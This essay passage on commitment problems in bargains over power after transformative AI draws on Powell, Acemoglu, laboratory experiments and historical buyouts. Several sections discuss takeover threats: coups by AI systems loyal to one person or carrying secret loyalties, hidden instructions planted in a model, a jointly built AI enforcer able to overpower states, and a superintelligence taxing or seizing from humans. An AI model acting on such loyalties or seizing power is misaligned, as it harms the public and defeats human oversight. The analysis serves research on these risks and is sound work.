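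If the rising side's chance rose to only 70%, the same calculation would give 4.96, and a peaceful deal would be possible. Under Powell's general condition, fighting is certain if the rising side's gain in power, measured by how much more it will be able to secure by force, exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. He treats Acemoglu and Robinson's models of coups, in which the poor cannot credibly promise to keep buying off the rich, as cases of the same mechanism.

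Powell is cautious about how often this happens. The condition requires a very large shift in power, and countries can usually offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state legislatures, where a few seats can transfer control, and he thinks it has limited relevance to places with weak institutions. But an intelligence explosion is more or less by definition a very large and very fast shift.

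This means that AI agreements should address shifts in power before they divide future wealth. In Forethought's example, a promise of 5,000 units each is worth little if one side's chance of taking everything can rise from 50% to 99% in a few months. An agreement that limited how fast either side's capabilities could grow would keep the shift small and give the division of wealth some chance of lasting. Powell's model treats changes in power as outside the players' control, so it does not rule out an agreement that controls those changes, though that agreement would also need to be enforced.

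### AI systems that bind their owners, and a jointly built enforcer

Each government could hand some of its authority to an AI system that would punish a violation even when punishment no longer served that government's interests. The United States and China might also each install AI-controlled systems that would damage their own country if it cheated, by enough to make cheating unprofitable. Such commitments are attractive in theory because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains, if one party can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other will want to cooperate too.

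China would have to verify that the American system worked as described, that it was in control, and that no engineer could switch it off. No one can yet reliably predict a model's behavior from its weights. The owner is also best placed to take control of the system, since it runs on the owner's hardware, and whoever trained the model could have hidden an instruction in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. This gives governments a reason to put more decisions, including mistaken ones, beyond human correction. The same technology would also make threats more believable, such as blackmail with AI-controlled weapons.

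Two great powers can at least insist on inspecting each other. To hold its own ruler to a bargain, a public would need inspectors the ruler could not dismiss, and a country with such inspectors already has some of the checks that Acemoglu's ruler does not face.

Forethought's boldest suggestion is that the rivals jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold the agreement. Any human organisation strong enough for this job would be well worth capturing. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer might avoid this problem, because both sides would design its motives together and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to check. Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not, partly because governments could combine them.

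The two sides would have to verify the enforcer's goals and be confident that those goals would survive upgrades and attacks. The country that hosted its data centres or the engineers who maintained it might capture it. Mohseni makes the more basic objection that binding institutions only move the alignment question (whether an AI system's goals match those of the people it affects) to the enforcer. An enforcer that can overpower both the United States and China is itself an AI power holder, and nobody could enforce its promises. Even a faithful enforcer would uphold whatever its founders had agreed, including a deal between two leaders to keep their own citizens out of power.

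Joint design has one advantage over a winner's promise, because both sides can walk away while they are building the enforcement device. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI, and they will do so if they expect a worse deal afterwards, even when continuing could have left both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would prevent that loss. But the device that enforces the promise has to constrain a party that may later be smart enough to get around it, and its terms depend on who has bargaining power when the parties write them. People would therefore need to build it while they can still refuse to go ahead.

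## Evidence on when such bargains hold

### A bargain in the laboratory

*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) draws on four surveys of laboratory experiments and concludes that Coase's original theorem holds there under its original assumptions, and sometimes under looser ones. But in the classic experiments, the experimenter enforces the agreement. One player has the right to choose among several pairs of payments, the other can offer money for a better choice, and if they sign an agreement, the experimenter pays them accordingly.

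In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) weakened or removed that guarantee. They simplified Acemoglu's model into a short game and paid 160 students at an Argentine university to play it in pairs. The instructions used neutral labels, but one player was in effect a ruler and the other a citizen.

The citizen chooses an effort level, e, between 0 and 1. Effort produces an income of 0.5 + 2e, and leisure is worth (1 − e²)/2. The citizen and the ruler therefore have 2.5 points to share if the citizen works fully, and 1 point if the citizen does no work. Before any work begins, the citizen offers the ruler a payment for stepping down. The ruler either accepts or stays in office and promises a tax level. If a promise turns out not to bind, the player in power can ignore it, and a ruler can take the whole income.

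The four versions of the game differed only in whose promises were binding. Each had 80 paid rounds.

| Whose promise binds | Predicted total | Actual total | Rulers who stepped down | Ruler's average | Citizen's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 8 of 80 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| The ruler's, 25% of the time | 1.88 | 1.53 | 3 of 80 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| The ruler's, 75% of the time | 2.50 | 1.96 | 2 of 80 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
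| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 41 of 80 | 1.11 | 0.90 |

Strong commitment raised the total by about 30%, whichever player had it. This supports Acemoglu's main claim. But when the ruler's promise had a one-in-four chance of binding, citizens worked hardly any harder than when it was worthless, and the total barely changed, although the theory predicted that it would nearly double.

When nobody could make a binding promise, players also cooperated more than selfish people would. Galiani and colleagues attribute this partly to altruism and a wish to repay trust. The best test of an unsecured buyout is the 13 cases in which a ruler stepped down with no guarantee of payment. On average, the citizens had promised these rulers nearly 2 points each and paid them less than half a point. That is more than the zero that theory predicts, but only about a quarter of what was promised. Thirteen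 cases are too few to estimate the fraction precisely.

In the last version of the game, the citizen's promise was completely safe, so every ruler should have stepped down, but almost half refused. Lack of trust can't explain the refusals. The size of the offer seems to have made the difference, because citizens offered an average of 1.19 points to the rulers who accepted and 0.74 to those who refused. In theory, a ruler should take anything above 0.5, since citizens who expect to lose everything will not work. Real citizens worked a little anyway, and rulers who stayed earned 1.02, so it made sense to turn down 0.74. Citizens whose offers were refused ended up with 0.49 on average, while those whose offers were accepted got 1.30.

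So a perfect enforcer does not guarantee a deal, even in a game this simple. An earlier experiment that Galiani and colleagues describe also suggests that an imperfect enforcer may be of little use. Juergen Bracht and Nick Feltovich let one player put down a deposit, which that player would lose by keeping all the proceeds of the other's investment. The other player invested only when the deposit was large. The players were students playing for about $20, and none of them could overpower the experimenter, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to promises than about what a real ruler would do.

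### What happened to people who gave up power

Britain paid its slave owners to accept abolition. The Act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people and granted their owners £20 million, which The Independent puts at 40% of government spending in 1834. The owners did not have to wait long for the money. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes how the government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and began paying owners in cash in August 1835. It paid the other £5 million in government stock, mostly to owners in colonies where abolition had a slower timetable. Most recipients sold the stock immediately, and by 1844 they held almost none of the £3.4 million that Anson and Bennett traced.

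Besides speeding up the payments, the loan moved the risk of nonpayment from the owners to the government's lenders. Owners with an annual pension would have depended on later Parliaments, which no longer needed their consent. The government had a strong reason to repay its lenders because it would want to borrow again. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* dates the clearing of the last of the debt to 2015.

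The owners also received part of their compensation in labour. The Act required freed people to keep working for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", for up to six years. Abolitionists campaigned against apprenticeship, and the colonial legislatures ended it in 1838, two years early for field workers. The owners kept their cash compensation but lost the remaining labour, which was the part of the bargain that depended on the future.

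Britain's compensation of slave owners is somewhat encouraging for buyouts. The owners were a powerful lobby, but Parliament was stronger and could enforce abolition once it had paid them. Acemoglu's ruler has no authority above him to enforce such a bargain. Parliament paid no compensation to the freed people, who had the best claim to it.

Japan's government took longer to pay its samurai, the hereditary warriors whose stipends used up a large part of its budget. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds worth between five and fourteen years' income, at interest rates mostly between 5% and 7%. Samurai with the smallest stipends got the best terms. A bond worth fourteen years' income at 7% paid 98% of the old stipend in interest each year, whereas one worth five years' income at 5% paid only a quarter. The government honoured the bonds, but it printed a lot of money to put down a samurai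 rebellion in 1877, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so a bondholder's fixed interest bought about half as much rice. Prices fell again in the early 1880s, but many samurai had already sold their bonds by then.

The samurai could not hold out for better terms. The government had introduced conscription in 1873, and Carvalho mentions that their skill with the sword was no match for peasants with modern rifles and artillery. They had lost most of their power before anyone compensated them, which may be why the compensation was so uneven.

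Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in August 2003 in exchange for a promise of asylum in Nigeria. Rebels were attacking the capital, and a war crimes court in Sierra Leone had already indicted him. In March 2006 Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand him over, and Nigeria agreed. Border guards caught him trying to reach Cameroon. The Sierra Leone court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

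This outcome is hard to regret, and Taylor's critics said he had broken the terms of his asylum by meddling in Liberian politics. But it shows why it is difficult to persuade a ruler to accept safety in exchange for power. Nobody can provide safety in advance. Nigeria had to keep protecting Taylor year after year, against growing foreign pressure, when he had nothing left to offer in return. The next ruler who hears such an offer has good reason to discount it.

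Extending the vote is a different kind of settlement because it gives the side that doubts the promise power instead of money. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* summarises Acemoglu and Robinson's account of it. As in the Royal Swedish Academy's example, the rich cannot head off a revolt by promising money, because the poor expect the payments to stop once the danger passes. The vote makes the temporary advantage of the poor last. Once most people can vote, the typical voter sets taxes even when no revolt threatens, and the rich can undo this only with broad consent or a coup.

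This is a theory of why elites gave way, and historians have other explanations for the same reforms, such as competition between parties for new supporters. But the mechanism is older than mass voting. Galiani and colleagues cite Douglass North and Barry Weingast's study of England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Before the revolution, the king struggled to borrow because he could not credibly promise to repay. Afterwards, Parliament controlled spending, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and future kings knew that Parliament could remove them. These limits on the king's power made it easier for him to borrow because lenders had more reason to trust his promises. It's hard to imagine a British government raising £15 million to pay off slave owners without that change.

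### Whether AI power holders would still need the public

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the rich share power because they fear revolution. Most rulers also need people to work and fight for them. Several authors expect AI to remove both reasons for restraint.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, compares AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse governments, perhaps because their rulers do not need a productive population. AI could put every government in that position. The series also gives a military example. In the Bronze Age, metal for weapons was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more widely spread. Armies of AI-controlled robots might reverse that change. According to the series, culture and institutions can resist such incentives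 for a long time, but people with no power probably cannot rely on the generosity of those who have it.

Carvalho adds that elites would have reason to undo earlier reforms, such as public education, as well as refuse new ones. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and much of it depends on AI and robots becoming cheaper than people at nearly everything.

A ruler might not have to wait for that. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, whereas AI systems loyal to one person would not. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup if they could keep other forces from intervening, so the plotters might need to automate only part of an army. They could then use AI to replace workers who went on strike, as well as their own allies.

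That last possibility creates a commitment problem for the plotters. A general who helps a company's chief executive seize power will want a share of it, but the executive can't credibly promise one if AI systems will soon make the general unnecessary, so a sensible general should refuse to help. Forethought does not make this argument. The commitment problem would also give no protection against a plot that needed no human accomplices, such as one that relied on AI systems with secret loyalties.

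The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic, even about an AI system that cares nothing for people. His *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) considers a superintelligence that wants the zinc people produce. If people can punish theft, it will trade for the zinc. If they can't, but can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, it will take only part of the zinc so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, it will tax them, because people who lose everything stop producing.

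In the last case, the outcome depends on how patient the superintelligence is. Suppose taking everything yields 10 units now and 1 unit in each later period, while a tax yields 6 units in every period. The superintelligence will prefer the tax if it values the next period's income at more than about 44% of this period's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. This is the self-enforcing promise from Acemoglu's model, with an AI system as the ruler, but it is far from a fair bargain. The superintelligence never trades, and Thompson accepts that the same reasoning would apply to a slave owner who keeps his slaves healthy.

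In his most original case, a superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing, and the superintelligence has to pay in advance if it wants more. People then deliver because they fear punishment. This reverses the order in Acemoglu's model, where citizens invest first and have to hope that their rulers won't take the returns. But his case assumes that people keep the advance. A superintelligence that could seize any amount of zinc could presumably also take back its payment, unless people had already eaten it or spent it on medical treatment.

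A bigger difficulty is that all of this depends on people making something the superintelligence wants. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that even a superintelligence that is better at mining zinc may have more valuable things to do. That argument fails if a machine could produce more zinc with the land and energy that keep a miner alive. Goldstein and Salib, who are also optimists, acknowledge that human wages could fall if AI systems and people compete for the same scarce inputs. Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient superintelligence to limit the harm it does them, but it isn't clear what they would offer it.

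Goldstein and Salib give more weight to people's votes than to their labor as a source of bargaining power. They expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution, and they reject the comparison with oil states. In the standard theory of such states, a government can ignore its citizens if its income comes from abroad, or from an asset it owns that takes few people to run. A government that taxes privately owned AI systems still depends on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. If one company owned all the AI, they argue, a democratic majority could expropriate the company. They also doubt that revolution will become impossible, because new technology may give ordinary people powerful weapons.

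This account is reasonable for a democracy in which ownership is widespread and officials still obey election results, but it is weaker elsewhere. The owners' power to withhold taxes does not help people who own no AI. A government that expropriated a single dominant company would own the asset that produced its income, as in the theory of oil states. Goldstein and Salib cite Norway in reply, where the state has a large stake in the oil industry and remains responsive to voters. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs people to staff its army and police. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that politics might be extremely different if the government owned one dominant AI system.

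### AI income as resource income

One can treat AI income as a form of R, the natural-resource income in Acemoglu's model. This comparison is an inference from the model, and it fits best if the ruler controls data centres, factories and armed forces that need hardly any people.

In the earlier numerical example, R was 0.2 and the citizens' work added a net 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Suppose AI raises R to 20 and changes nothing else. An efficient bargain is just as feasible as before, because R doesn't appear in the basic condition for it. But even if citizens had an outside enforcer and all the bargaining power, they would get only the 0.5 that their work adds, which is now about 2% of the total. If the bargain fails, they get 0.15, and the total shrinks by less than 2%.

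Acemoglu worried that failed bargains keep whole societies poor. Here the bargain could succeed and the economy could be almost perfectly efficient, while the public received almost none of the gains. Even the 0.15 depends on citizens being able to retreat to an informal economy the ruler can't reach. A ruler who had AI surveillance, or a use for citizens' land and electricity, might deny them that option.

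In this example, the public's share depends much more on whether the armed forces, human or automated, would let it remove a ruler than on whether anyone still needs its labour. With R still at 20 and the discount factor at 0.9, suppose citizens have a one-in-five chance of removing a ruler who grabs everything. Because he would then risk losing a fortune, he would keep to a bargain that paid him about 5.8 per period, which would leave the public with as much as 14.7. If loyal AI forces cut the chance of removal to one in a hundred, the most the public could get would be 2.2, and with no chance of removal it would be 0.4. These are best cases, and they assume that people could bear the consequences of trying to remove him.
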